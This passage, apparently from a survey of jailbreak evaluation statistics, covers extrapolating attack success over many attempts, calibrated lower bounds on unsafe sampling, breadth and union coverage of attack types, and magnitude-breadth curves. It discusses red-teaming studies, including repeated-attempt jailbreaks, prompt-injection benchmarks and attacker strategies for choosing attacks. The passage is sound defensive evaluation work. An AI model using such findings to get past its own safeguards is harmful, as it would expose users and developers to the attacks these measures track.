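Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, using three attack types, two models and two automated judges. For each of the 12 combinations they made 10,000 attempts per request, which gave them an accurate ASR@1000. They then tried to predict ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request, drawn from the same 10,000.

The abstract reports a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points for SABER, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut that uses observed rates. The introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, but the 12 rows of the results table average 1.66. A passage about one of the charts gives errors of 1.8 and 9.4 for what appear to be the same budgets. SABER is far more accurate than the shortcut in every version.

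SABER's largest error was 6 points, for a text-alteration attack on GPT-4.1-mini. The shortcut predicted 67%, SABER predicted 82.5%, and the true figure was 88.6%. SABER's estimate was too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two. The paper acknowledges this tendency to underestimate, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety evaluation.

This was also a fairly easy test. The attacks eventually broke between 72% and 100% of requests, so there were plenty of successes to fit, and the predictions went only ten times beyond the data. α would be much harder to estimate for a model on which 100 attempts break two requests out of 159. The paper's test of predicting how many attempts are needed for an ASR of 95% was easier still, because it started from 200 attempts and the correct answers were 223, 320 and 484.

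Nine of the 12 combinations passed a statistical check of the Beta assumption, one was marginal, and two failed. The paper attributes the misfits partly to an excess of requests that almost never or almost always break, which suggests two separate groups rather than the single continuous spread assumed in the model. The model's predictions were still off by at most 2.3 points in the two failed cases, but a misfit among the hardest requests would matter more at larger budgets.

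### When the exponent changes

Errors were larger in a longer test, which ran to 10,000 attempts. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, attacked two small Qwen models with 400 AdvBench requests and measured the exponent at different budgets. A true power law has a constant exponent, but the measured one rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Making ten times as many attempts removes about a fifth of the surviving requests at an exponent of 0.1, and 99% at an exponent of 2.

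Part of that rise is compatible with a Beta distribution, because SABER's exact formula also starts with a small exponent, which approaches α only once N is well above β. The direct comparison of predictions is stronger evidence. Biroli fitted several statistical models to data from up to 100 attempts and used them to predict how many requests would survive at larger budgets. SABER's Beta fit was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other, while Biroli's own fit was wrong by a factor of about 1.2. Power laws fitted directly to the curve were sometimes wrong by a factor of 20.

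In Biroli's model, the logarithms of the success rates are roughly normally distributed. This distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so the curve falls faster at large N. That would also help explain why SABER's estimates of the ASR tend to be too low. However, the comparison favours Biroli's model because its fit used 30,000 responses per request (300 to each of 100 variants), three times the 10,000 attempts it was used to predict. It is therefore still unclear whether the method can save an evaluator money.

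The estimate also depends on the size of the test set. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once the attack has broken nearly all the others, the curve depends on that request alone. The expected share of unbroken requests then falls exponentially, which can look like a sudden collapse of the model's defences. On one of the Qwen models with a lenient judge, the exponential fall began at around 100 attempts. When Biroli repeated the analysis with random subsets of the requests, it began later in the larger subsets. An estimate for these 400 requests and an estimate for harmful requests in general are therefore different quantities, and the gap widens with N.

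Truncating the data by dropping the unbroken requests from the fit would have made the models look weaker than they were. For Llama 3.1, one of three other models Biroli fitted, leaving out requests with too few successes to fit individually would have roughly doubled the estimated typical success rate, from about 6% to 13%.

### Requests that may never fall

A Beta distribution allows success rates arbitrarily close to zero but gives no probability to a rate of exactly zero. SABER and Biroli's model therefore both imply that an attack will eventually succeed on every request if it is repeated enough times. Some requests may never succumb to a given attack, for example because a filter might block every version of the request that the attack can produce.

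Suppose that evaluators make 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. Forty requests break on at least 20 attempts each, and the other 60 never break. The 60 appear to be a separate group, with 6,000 failed attempts between them, so the upper bound on their average success rate is about 0.05%. Several assumptions fit these results but lead to very different predictions:

| Assumption about the 60 unbroken requests | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
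|---|---|---|
| They never break | 40% | 40% |
| Each has a success rate of 0.01% | 46% | 78% |
| Each has a success rate of 0.05% | 64% | 99.6% |
| They follow a power law with α = 0.1 | 52% | 62% |

Making 10,000 attempts at each of the 60 requests will break 99% of them if they all share the 0.05% rate, and none if they are immune. A rate of 0.05% is barely consistent with the data, but a rate of 0.01% would produce 6,000 straight failures more than half the time. Only the first row, read as a lower limit, needs no assumption about what happens after attempt 100, because a request that has broken stays broken.

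Pooling the 6,000 failures is reasonable here because there is a wide gap between the two groups. Without that gap, the pooled upper bound can be far too low. If all 100 requests had a success rate of 0.5%, about 61 of them would survive 100 attempts by luck, and pooling their failures would give an upper bound of 0.05%, a tenth of their true rate. The mistake would be visible in the other 39 requests, since most of them would have broken only once.

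Feng and colleagues describe an extension for immune requests. A share π of requests has a success rate of exactly zero, and the rest follow the Beta distribution:

ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) × [1 − Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × N^(−α)]

The curve then levels off at 1 − π. π is hard to estimate because a request that never breaks and one that breaks once in a million attempts produce the same 100 failures. The fitted value of π therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the Beta distribution near zero. Evaluators who use the extension could show the forecast for several values of π, including zero.

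More attempts help only slowly, since even 10,000 failures at one request leave an upper bound of 0.03%.

The judge's false alarms build up over repeated attempts and can also make immune requests appear to break. Biroli used two judges, one of which flagged 4.4% of responses as harmful and the other 0.3%. In a human audit on one model, 14% of the responses flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the second. Under the stricter labels, as many as 43 of the 400 requests never broke. An extrapolation to thousands of attempts therefore needs people to check the successes on the hardest requests, because a single false flag is enough to count an unbroken request as broken.

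### A lower bound in place of a forecast

Evaluators can avoid assuming a shape for the distribution by asking a more modest question. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict a number of samples that a given prompt will probably survive. If T is the number of the first unsafe response and L the bound for that prompt, a 90% bound should satisfy

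P(T ≥ L) ≥ 90%

This bound is usually far below the average time to failure. A prompt that produces an unsafe response 0.1% of the time takes 1,000 samples to fail on average, but it has a 10% chance of failing within about 105 samples.

The researchers first train a model to predict, from a prompt's text, how long the prompt will last before failing. This model can be inaccurate, so they correct it on a separate calibration set. They decide in advance how many responses to sample for each prompt in that set, then estimate how often prompts fail before their predicted bounds. They choose the most ambitious setting that keeps this estimated rate within 10%.

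Censoring complicates the second stage. If a prompt's bound is 500 and its run stopped after 100 safe responses, we can't tell whether the bound would have held. The method therefore uses only prompts that were allotted enough samples to check the bound, and it weights each one by the inverse of its probability of being allotted that many. The researchers set these probabilities, so they know the weights exactly.

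The resulting guarantee holds for any language model and however poor the first-stage predictions are. It has a margin that depends on the number of calibration prompts, n, and the largest possible weight, γ. With probability 1 − δ over the calibration data, coverage is at least

90% − √[(2γ² + 5) × log(1/δ) / n]

With 20,000 calibration prompts and a δ of 5%, the guaranteed coverage is about 87% if every weight is 1, but only about 72% if weights can reach 10. Weights can get that large if the bounds can go up to 1,000 samples and the budget averages 100 per prompt. Actual coverage can be much closer to 90% than the guarantee is.

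The method allows successive responses to depend on each other, so in principle it covers an attacker who learns from each refusal. However, it assumes that the prompts are drawn independently from the same population as future prompts, and that the sampling limits don't depend on the responses. The assumption about prompts is hard to justify for real attackers, who choose their requests and change them over time.

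The guarantee also holds only on average across prompts, not within every group of them. The 10% of bounds that fail could all be for prompts on the most dangerous topic. Davidov and colleagues warn against selecting the prompts with the highest bounds and assuming that 90% of those bounds will hold. A developer who used the bounds to decide which prompts need no further checks would make this mistake.

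They tested the method by having Llama 3.2 1B complete about 99,000 sentence openings from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. The experiment used about 30 million responses, which an automated classifier labelled as toxic or not. With the best way of dividing the samples, coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget, and the bounds rose as the budget grew. The uncorrected predictions were too conservative on this dataset but not conservative enough on simulated data, so evaluators can't assume that an uncorrected bound is conservative. The experiment didn't include jailbreaks, and it assumed the classifier's labels were correct.

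### Dividing up the attempts

The best way to divide a fixed number of attempts among requests depends on what evaluators want to estimate. For SABER, adding requests usually helps more than adding attempts at each one. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. With real data and about 800 attempts (the paper's table lists 8,000), 80 requests with ten attempts each gave a smaller average error (2.98 points) than 159 requests with five (3.42) or 40 with 20 (3.46). This advice relies on the Beta distribution being right. Ten attempts at a request are too few to distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from immunity, so the forecast for the hardest requests would come almost entirely from the assumed shape of the distribution.

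Davidov and colleagues instead give each calibration prompt either enough samples to check its bound or none at all, because a run that stops short of the bound can't be used to check it. Their method sets each prompt's chance of being tested to keep the average weight as low as the budget allows. Chances below 100% are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples needed. Suppose one prompt needs 100 samples, another needs 400, and the budget for both is 300. The first is always tested, while the second has a 50% chance of being tested and counts double if it is.

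Both schemes set the number of attempts in advance. An evaluator may want to decide during the run instead, for instance by stopping at the first success and using the remaining attempts on other requests. A Beta-binomial fit allows this if the decisions depend only on recorded results. If the first success comes on attempt 7, the request enters the fit as one success in seven attempts, and the stopping rule does not change the fitted α and β. The calibrated bound does not allow this, because its guarantee requires limits that don't depend on the responses.

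Researchers began to address adaptive budgets for such bounds in 2026. Feldman and Romano, two of Davidov's co-authors, study the problem for jailbreaks in *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?*. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) covers a stream of tasks in which an evaluator predicts an upper limit on each AI agent's running time. If a user's run ends before the predicted limit, the evaluator may continue it to check whether the limit was right. The evaluator then subtracts the full extra time from a fixed budget, even if the task finishes early, so the total extra time can't exceed the budget. When too little remains to reach the next limit, the evaluator stops and reports that the budget has run out. The rules explicitly forbid recording the missing result as zero.

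## Counting how many attack types succeed

Breadth, which separates the two invented models where the plain average does not, is the share of attack types whose success rate is above a stated threshold:

breadth above t = (number of types with a success rate above t) / (number of types tried)

| Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 5% | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 10% | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
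| 20% | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Model B looks weaker at the low thresholds and stronger at the highest one, so an evaluator who chose the threshold after seeing the results could choose the winner. (Plotting the count at every threshold avoids the choice.)

The threshold also has to suit the budget. With a detection floor of 2.95%, the data can't show whether any particular failed type on model A has a true success rate above 1%, but they can limit how many of the eight failed types do. If three of them had true rates of 1% or more, the chance of all 300 of their attempts failing would be below 5%. So, with 95% confidence, at most two of the eight are above 1%, and between two and four of all ten types are.

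Evaluators also count other things that could go by the name of breadth. The test of Mistral-7B by Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, with 36 configurations of one attack and 100 requests from seven categories of harm, gives four different answers:

| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Attack types that succeeded | 1 of 1 |
| Variants of the attack that succeeded | 21 of 36 |
| Requests broken by at least one variant | 100 of 100 |
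| Harm categories with a broken request | 7 of 7 |

Only the top row measures breadth as defined above, and it is almost useless here because the test covered only one attack type. FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak likewise applies to requests, not attack types.

### The count grows with effort

When evaluators count every attack type that succeeds at least once, the effective threshold on success rate depends on the number of attempts, although it is nominally zero. An attack type with a 0.5% success rate has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 1,000. If all ten types had that rate, evaluators testing the same model would count about four of them with 100 attempts per type and all ten with 1,000.

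Effort can also vary within one table. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 30 published attacks on ten models, using the same requests and the same judge. Each attack kept the default settings from its original paper. Some attacks produce a single prompt, while others draw many candidates or keep revising a prompt in response to the model's answers. Using the default settings is a fair way to compare the attacks as their inventors designed them, but a count of how many succeed would mix successes that took little effort with ones that took a lot.

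Ecologists have the same difficulty when they compare the number of species in two forests, because whoever catches more insects finds more species. They correct for this with rarefaction, which calculates how many species a smaller sample would have contained. The formula for a request's ASR@N also gives the probability that m of an attack type's attempts, picked at random, include at least one success. Adding these probabilities for all types gives the expected number of successful types at m attempts each. For ten attempts, this is again about two on model A and six on model B.

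Suppose a team with a larger budget tests a third model, C, with 1,000 attempts per type, and every type succeeds five times. All ten types have worked, just as on model B. But if the results are rarefied to 100 attempts per type, each type on model C has only a 41% chance of showing a success, so the expected count is 4.1, compared with ten for model B.

Rarefaction requires that the order of attempts doesn't matter, so it can't be used for attackers who learn as they go. It also gives the wrong answer if evaluators stop at the first success. When a run ends with a success on attempt 7, the formula gives a 5/7 chance of a success within five attempts, although none of the first five succeeded. For such runs, the discovery curve gives the right figure directly.

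Ecologists also estimate how many species they have missed. In its simplest form, the Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next specimen belongs to a new species as the number of species seen exactly once divided by the sample size. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as species discovery, and *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the method to the conditions a machine-learning system encounters in use.

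The same method is hard to defend for estimating the number of undiscovered attack types, because evaluators choose their types from a list rather than sampling them at random. It is easier to defend for an open competition. If 20 types appeared exactly once among 1,000 successful entries, the chance that the next success uses a new type is about 2%, provided that it comes from the same sort of participant. The estimate also depends on what counts as a new type.

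### Near-duplicates and families

If the evaluators of model A add five rewordings of type 1 and all of them work, breadth rises from 2 of 10 (20%) to 7 of 15 (47%), though nobody has learned anything new about the model. Adding five rewordings of type 3, which never worked, would instead lower breadth from 20% to 13%.

Counting families of similar types instead of individual types removes this effect but can change the comparison between models. If types 3 to 10 are variants of one method, there are three families. Model A's breadth then rises from 20% to 67% (2 of 3), while model B's stays at 100% (3 of 3).

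Families with more members also get more attempts. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and each member gets 100 attempts, a family of eight has a 98% chance of at least one success, compared with 39% for a family of one. Evaluators therefore need to rarefy families to a common number of attempts too.

There is no agreed list of attack families. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks into seven families by how they work and notes where these overlap with earlier schemes. Its impersonation family corresponds to a category with a different name in each of three other classifications. Fang and colleagues classify attacks in two independent ways, by how they search for a prompt (four groups) and by how they package the request (five groups). Their 30 attacks could therefore count as 30 types, as four or five families, or as up to 20 combinations.

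Some attacks belong to more than one family. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students attack an Italian language model. They labelled each of the 1,364 conversations with every technique it contained, so one success can count for several families. The MLCommons benchmark instead assigns each attack to a single category based on its dominant mechanism.

Counting two attack types separately adds little information if they always succeed and fail on the same requests. Evaluators can check a grouping by testing whether two types have the same outcome more often than the difficulty of the requests would explain. Some overlap is expected because most attacks succeed on the easiest requests.

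A large benchmark can also cover a narrow range of attack types. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares prompt-injection benchmarks on nine properties of an attack and finds that a large benchmark can concentrate on a few of these, and that even several benchmarks together leave many combinations untested. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) maps benchmarks onto a 24-cell grid of attack classes and counts six cells as covered, or four if the two with only partial coverage are excluded. Breadth on a given model is a share of what evaluators tried, and these audits suggest that they try a small part of what exists.

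### The effective number of types

Some evaluators prefer a measure that needs no threshold. Let q_j be type j's share of the total when all the success rates are added up. The inverse Simpson index, also from ecology, is

effective number of types = 1 / Σ q_j²

If N types have equal success rates and the rest have rates of zero, the effective number is N. On model A the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so the effective number is 1/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 1.9. On model B it is 8.8, a little below ten because the rates are unequal.

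The zeros hardly affect the effective number. Setting all eight failed types on model A to 0.37%, the upper bound on their average rate, raises it only from 1.9 to 2.0, because squaring the shares makes small ones negligible. *ASPIRE* (2026), an automated system for finding prompt-injection weaknesses in AI agents, uses a closely related measure, the Gini–Simpson index, 1 − Σ q_j². This is the probability that two successes picked at random come from different categories, which is 0.48 for model A and 0.89 for model B. ASPIRE applies the index to the consequences of the attack, the method and the place where the attacker hid the instruction. The paper notes that the index is insensitive to rare categories, but describes it as useful for showing whether a few easy weaknesses dominate the results.

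The effective number ignores how high the success rates are. Dividing all of model B's rates by ten would leave it at 8.8, and a model on which ten types each succeed once in 1,000 attempts would score ten. The index can also rise when a model improves. Reducing type 1's success rate on model A from 60% to 40% would raise the effective number from 1.9 to 2.0. It is undefined when no attempts succeed and always 1 when only one does. It is useful for describing how successes are distributed, but only beside an average that shows how common they are.

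### Union coverage

Union coverage is the share of requests that at least one attack or variant breaks. A defender can't work out this share from breadth or the effective number. Two attack types that each have a 40% success rate might break the same 40 requests out of 100, or 80 different ones. A table of success rates isn't enough either, because it doesn't show how many requests are broken by more than one attack.

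Maple, Kumar and Tapwal measured it for two attack families on small open models, using the same 100 requests from the HarmBench benchmark and HarmBench's automated judge throughout. They made nine variants of the PAIR attack by combining three templates with one, two or three rounds of conversation, and 36 variants of bijection learning by varying two settings. The union figures for PAIR below combine the three templates at three rounds.

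| Attack family | Model | Mean of variants | Best variant | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning | Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning | Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

They also propose a "variant sensitivity measure", which is the gap between the best variant's result and the mean across variants, divided by the best result. It is 0.31 and 0.43 for PAIR and between 0.80 and 0.86 for bijection learning, so the best variant's result alone would be very unrepresentative of bijection learning.

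Union coverage exceeded the best variant's by 18 to 33 percentage points. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal conclude that the variants complement each other, but the comparison is uneven because the best variant had one run at each request, while the union had three or 36. Repeating the best variant as often would also have broken more requests if its results vary from run to run, but the paper doesn't include this baseline.

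The published numbers allow a partial check of whether different templates succeed on different requests. With one round of conversation on Mistral-7B, the three PAIR templates broke 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and at least one template broke 48%. If their successes were independent, this union would be 1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76, or 49%. On Qwen3-0.6B, the observed union was 66%, against 68% under independence. At three rounds, the observed unions were 88% and 93%, against 93% and 96%. The union would be above the independent figure if each template specialised in different requests, but it was lower in all four cases. Trying several variants clearly breaks more requests than one run of the best, but these results don't show that using different templates works better than repeating the same one.

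*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an equal budget can matter. It uses 90 cases in which an AI agent reads material that an outsider has tampered with. Each case has up to three attacks aimed at the agent's objective and up to 15 aimed at five other things, such as its rules or its beliefs about the current situation. Averaged over five undefended models, attacks on the objective succeeded in 22.4 of the 90 cases, and the others succeeded in 48.6. Most of that gap was due to the number of attacks. When the researchers used rarefaction to calculate the expected result of drawing three attacks at random from each group, the success rates were 24.8% and 33.3%. The gap fell from 29 percentage points to about 8 (95% interval 2 to 15).

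Union coverage can also show what each attack contributes. Suppose that attack X breaks requests 1 to 60, Y breaks the same 60, and Z breaks requests 61 to 70. The union is 70 requests. Removing only X or only Y leaves the union unchanged, so measuring contribution this way gives neither attack any credit, even though they break 60 of the 70 requests. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, solves this by adding the attacks in every possible order and averaging what each one adds. For union coverage, this splits the credit for each request equally among the attacks that break it, so X and Y get 30 requests each and Z gets ten.

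Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, use the Shapley value to find which attacks are most useful to a defender. They score a set of attacks by how safe a model becomes when developers build a defence from it. In one experiment with Llama-3-8B, they ranked ten attack categories by success rate and by the safety each provided on its own. The two rankings were only weakly correlated (Spearman correlation 0.215, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation). The category with the highest success rate, 62%, ranked seventh in usefulness, and one that had never succeeded ranked second.

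With only ten categories, the correlation is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.7. Success rates were also useful for choosing four categories in a later experiment on Ministral-3-8B. The four most successful categories produced a safety score of 0.86, compared with 0.53 for random sets of four and 0.94 for the best set found, which included three of the same categories. When only two categories were chosen, the two most successful scored 0.57, slightly worse than random pairs, while the best pair found scored 0.85. A success rate of zero is therefore not a reason to drop an attack from the training material.

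### Does only the strongest attack matter?

Many security researchers would object that all this counting is beside the point, because an attacker doesn't use an average attack. Written out, the argument runs:

1. An attacker can use any of the attack types in the table.
2. The attacker knows which type succeeds most often against this model.
3. That type is also the best one for the attacker's own request.
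4. The developer doesn't block it first.
5. The attacker's chance of success is therefore the highest rate in the table, and the other rows are irrelevant.

On this view, model A is four times as vulnerable as model B because its highest attack success rate is 60% and model B's is 15%. The conclusion follows if all four assumptions hold. Even Maple, Kumar and Tapwal accept that the highest rate correctly summarises the strongest single configuration.

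The second assumption often fails, but the effect depends on what the attacker does instead. Someone who knows all ten types but not their success rates can try each of them once. This has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once on model A and a 65% chance on model B, so model A is still the weaker. Having to search among ten types provides little protection because it takes so few attempts. The number of types that succeed matters most when attackers know only a few. Someone who knows only one type, picked at random, and tries it 20 times has a 20% chance of success on model A and an 83% chance on model B.

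The share of attacks that work also matters when there are too many to try them all. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) had a model write 384 different attacks and ran each one 50 times. Many had success rates near zero, while a smaller group succeeded much more often. The paper points out that every repeat of an old attack uses an attempt that could have gone to a new one. An attacker without inside knowledge has to divide the budget between repeats and new attacks, and finds a working attack sooner if a larger share of attacks work.

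Union coverage is relevant to the third assumption. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best variant of bijection learning broke 17 out of 100 requests, and other variants broke another 26. Without the missing baseline, we can't tell whether those 26 needed a different variant or just another try, but a single run of the "strongest" attack would have failed on all of them.

The fourth assumption is the weakest, because developers do respond. If they block types 1 and 2, no remaining attack type is known to succeed on model A, but the highest success rate on model B falls only from 15% to 13%. Although model A is more vulnerable today, it is much easier to repair.

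Zhang, Bertran and colleagues observed something similar with a real defence, a filter that detects and removes planted instructions. It reduced the success rate of attacks on the agent's objective from 15.0% to 2.4%. Before the filter, the highest success rate among the six targets was 21.2%, for attacks on the agent's decision rules. With the filter, the highest was 12.1%, for attacks on its beliefs about the current state. An evaluation limited to attacks on the objective would have reported a fall of 84%, although the highest rate fell by only 43%.

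Some defences work against attacks their developers did not have in mind. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that rejected 96.6% of attacks on average after training on three kinds of harmful prompt. A version trained only on plain harmful requests, with no attack examples, rejected 96.4%. If a defence generalises this well, one repair can stop many of the attack types in the table at once, so the number that succeeded beforehand overstates the work needed.

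The highest success rate among the attack types is the right figure when the attacker is informed and the model won't change. A developer who wants to know how much is left to fix also needs to know how many attack types succeed.

### Breadth and untested attacks

The most ambitious reason for reporting breadth is that it might predict how a model will fare against untried attacks. If many different methods succeed against a model, it plausibly has a general weakness, whereas if only one does, the weakness is plausibly local. The evidence for this is indirect, and much of it comes from outside language models.

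The oldest test comes from image classification. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 image classifiers to resist particular kinds of deliberate distortion, then tested them on others. They scored each classifier against each attack on a scale where 100 means it does as well as the best classifier trained specifically against that attack. One common attack, called L∞, limits how far each pixel can change. When the researchers increased the strength of training against L∞ from moderate to the maximum, the score on that attack rose from 72 to 88, but the average over six unfamiliar attacks fell from 42 to 32.

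The same paper lists scores for 13 classifiers on two familiar attacks, L∞ and L2 (which limits the total change to the image), and on the six unfamiliar ones. Ranking the classifiers by their L∞ score gives a rank correlation of only 0.59 with their order on the unfamiliar attacks. Ranking them by the lower of their two familiar scores raises the correlation to 0.99. This supports the worst-case view, because the lower score is the result against the stronger attack. But L2 alone gives 0.97, and two familiar attacks are too few to separate the effect of breadth from that of the worst case.

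A test can also rank systems well but badly misestimate how robust they are. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested four systems that detect intrusions in computer networks. Their detection rate under the most damaging modifications of known attacks was 23.5 to 71.8 percentage points higher than their average rate on attack families left out of training. Robustness to the known attacks gave only a coarse ranking of the systems. Taking the worst result from many variants of known attacks therefore could not replace testing on a different family.

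Other tests with held-out families found almost no loss. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) trained a detector on all but one family of attacks, tested it on the family left out, and repeated this for four families. The detector caught at least 99.9% of the attacks each time, with no false alarms. All four families are attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, so the unfamiliar attacks had much in common with the familiar ones. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the outcome also depends on the detector. One method did reasonably well on some attack types but much worse on certain unseen ones, while the paper's own method stayed consistent.

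These studies test defences and detectors on new attacks, but they don't directly test whether breadth predicts anything. A direct test would use results for many attack types on many models, count breadth on half the types, and compare how well breadth, the mean rate and the highest rate each predict the models' ranking on the other half. Each family of attacks would have to stay within one half, since near-duplicates in both would make any measure look predictive. The 30 attacks and ten models in *Jailbreak Foundry* would be enough for a first attempt, though with ten models only a large difference between the three measures would be distinguishable from chance.

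## Showing magnitude and breadth in one curve

A magnitude–breadth curve shows breadth at every success rate instead of at one chosen threshold. The horizontal axis is a success rate, x, and the height is the share of attack types that succeed at least that often. Every curve starts at 100%, because every type has a success rate of at least zero. The curve steps down as x passes each type's rate and reaches zero after the highest rate.

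### Antibodies and virus strains

The curve comes from research on HIV vaccines. HIV has many strains, so researchers want to know how strongly a vaccinated person's antibodies act and against how many strains. A laboratory dilutes the person's blood serum in steps, records the greatest dilution that still blocks half of a virus's infections, and repeats the test for each virus in a panel. One person's results can include both left-censored and right-censored values, as with the antibody concentrations described earlier.

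Success rates have the same problem at the bottom of the scale but hardly at the top, since no rate can exceed 100%. For example, if an attack type succeeds in all 100 attempts, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is above 97%. A high curve is also a good result for a vaccine but a bad one for a model.

Huang, Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *Simultaneous evaluation of the magnitude and breadth of a left and right censored multivariate response*, discuss two approaches to evaluating magnitude and breadth together. They suggest ways to summarise such data and compare groups of people when readings are censored at either end or both. They applied the methods to Vax004, a large HIV vaccine trial, and used simulations to work out sample sizes and the chance of detecting a difference between groups. The vaccine had failed to protect people despite strong antibody responses in laboratory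 tests, as Gilbert, Wang and colleagues (2010) explain in *Magnitude and breadth of a nonprotective neutralizing antibody response*.

Researchers have since drawn the curves for other viruses. *Potency and breadth of human primary ZIKV immune sera* reports tests of people's serum against 11 Zika viruses. The geometric mean reading ranged from a dilution of 1:521 for one person to 1:2020 for another. The paper also plots each person's curve, because the curve keeps the result for every virus, unlike a mean.

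Vaccine trials usually compare groups by the area under each participant's curve. *Sequential Immunization with gp140 Boosts Immune Responses Primed by Modified Vaccinia Ankara* calculates this area from five viruses, then compares the average area in each of four vaccine groups with that in the placebo group. This test needs many participants per group. An evaluator comparing two models has only one curve for each, so they cannot use it.

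### When the curves cross

These are points on the curves for the two invented models:

| Success rate of at least | Attack types on model A | Attack types on model B |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20% | 100% |
| 5% | 20% | 90% |
| 8% | 20% | 80% |
| 10% | 20% | 60% |
| 13% | 20% | 30% |
| 14% | 20% | 20% |
| 15% | 20% | 10% |
| 40% | 20% | 0% |
| 60% | 10% | 0% |

Model B's curve is higher up to 13%. The two are level between 13% and 14%, and then model A's is higher until it ends at 60%.

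The curves for models A and B cross, and the arithmetic mean, geometric mean, median and maximum disagree about which model is weaker. They could not disagree if one model's curve were never below the other's and both models faced the same number of attack types. The strongest attack type on the first model would then be at least as strong as the strongest on the second, the second strongest at least as strong as its counterpart, and so on, so every summary would be at least as high for the first model. When the curves cross, neither model is weaker at every threshold, so anyone who ranks the two has decided, perhaps without noticing, which part of the curve matters most.

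A significance test doesn't remove the difficulty. The Zika paper compares people's curves with the Mantel–Cox test, also called the log-rank test, which Topol used on survival curves. For models A and B, with model A's eight zeros tied at the bottom, the test gives p = 0.66, which most readers would take to mean that the models are alike. The test adds up the differences along the whole curve, and model B's lead at low success rates nearly cancels model A's lead at high ones. It also treats the two curves as independent, although the same ten attack types produced both.

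Real curves cross too, sometimes because of very little data. *Antigenicity of hepatitis C virus E1E2 glycoprotein neutralizing sites is genotype independent* gives the breadth of seven antibodies at three concentrations. On a panel of 15 viruses, the antibody hAP33 neutralised 93%, 80% and 47% as the concentration fell, while HCV1 neutralised 87%, 87% and 40%. The curves cross twice, but each gap is a single virus (14 against 13, 12 against 13, and 7 against 6), so the crossings could easily be chance. The crossing on models A and B is more secure because the gaps on either side of it are large, although one or two more successes could move its exact position by a percentage point.

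### The area on a linear scale

The area under a magnitude–breadth curve looks like a natural way to combine magnitude and breadth. On an ordinary linear scale, however, it is simply the mean success rate. With J attack types, where type j has success rate p_j,

area = ∫ (1/J) Σ 1[p_j ≥ x] dx = (1/J) Σ ∫ 1[p_j ≥ x] dx = (1/J) Σ p_j

Here 1[p_j ≥ x] equals 1 when type j succeeds at least that often and 0 otherwise, and both integrals run from 0 to 1. Each type adds a horizontal strip of height 1/J and length p_j. On model B, type 1 adds a strip one tenth high and 0.15 long, with an area of 0.015. On model A there are two strips, of 0.06 and 0.04. The areas for both models come to 0.10, so an evaluator who reports the area beside the mean has printed the same number twice. (The area under a survival curve is an average time for the same reason.)

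The tie depends on the budget. If an attacker makes ten attempts with each type, a success rate of p becomes 1 − (1 − p)^10. The mean then rises to 62% for model B but only 20% for model A, where two types almost always succeed and the other eight never do. The curves still cross, because extra attempts raise success rates without changing the order of the types, but the crossing moves from 13–14% to 75–78%. A curve is therefore no easier to interpret than an average if the number of attempts isn't stated.

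### The area on a logarithmic scale

Antibody researchers often plot readings on a log10 scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same distance. A logarithmic scale can't start at zero, so someone has to choose a starting rate, f. The area is then

area = (1/J) Σ log10[max(p_j, f) / f]

When f is 1%, an attack type that succeeds 10% of the time contributes 1 to the sum, a type that always succeeds contributes 2, and a type at or below 1% contributes nothing. Many weak attack types now count for more than a few strong ones, and the areas are 0.34 for model A and 0.96 for model B.

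This area is also a familiar average in another form. Multiplying f by 10 to the power of the area gives the geometric mean, with every rate below f raised to f. For f = 1%, that is 2.2% for model A and 9.1% for model B, and the choice of f matters as much here as it did for the geometric mean:

| Start of the scale | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 3% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 1% | 0.34 | 0.96 |
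| 0.1% | 0.54 | 1.96 |

Moving the start from 1% to 0.1% adds 1 to model B's area, because all ten types exceed both rates, but only 0.2 to model A's. Model A has the larger area if the start is above about 7%. An evaluator could therefore choose the winner by choosing the start, just as they could by choosing a single threshold for breadth.

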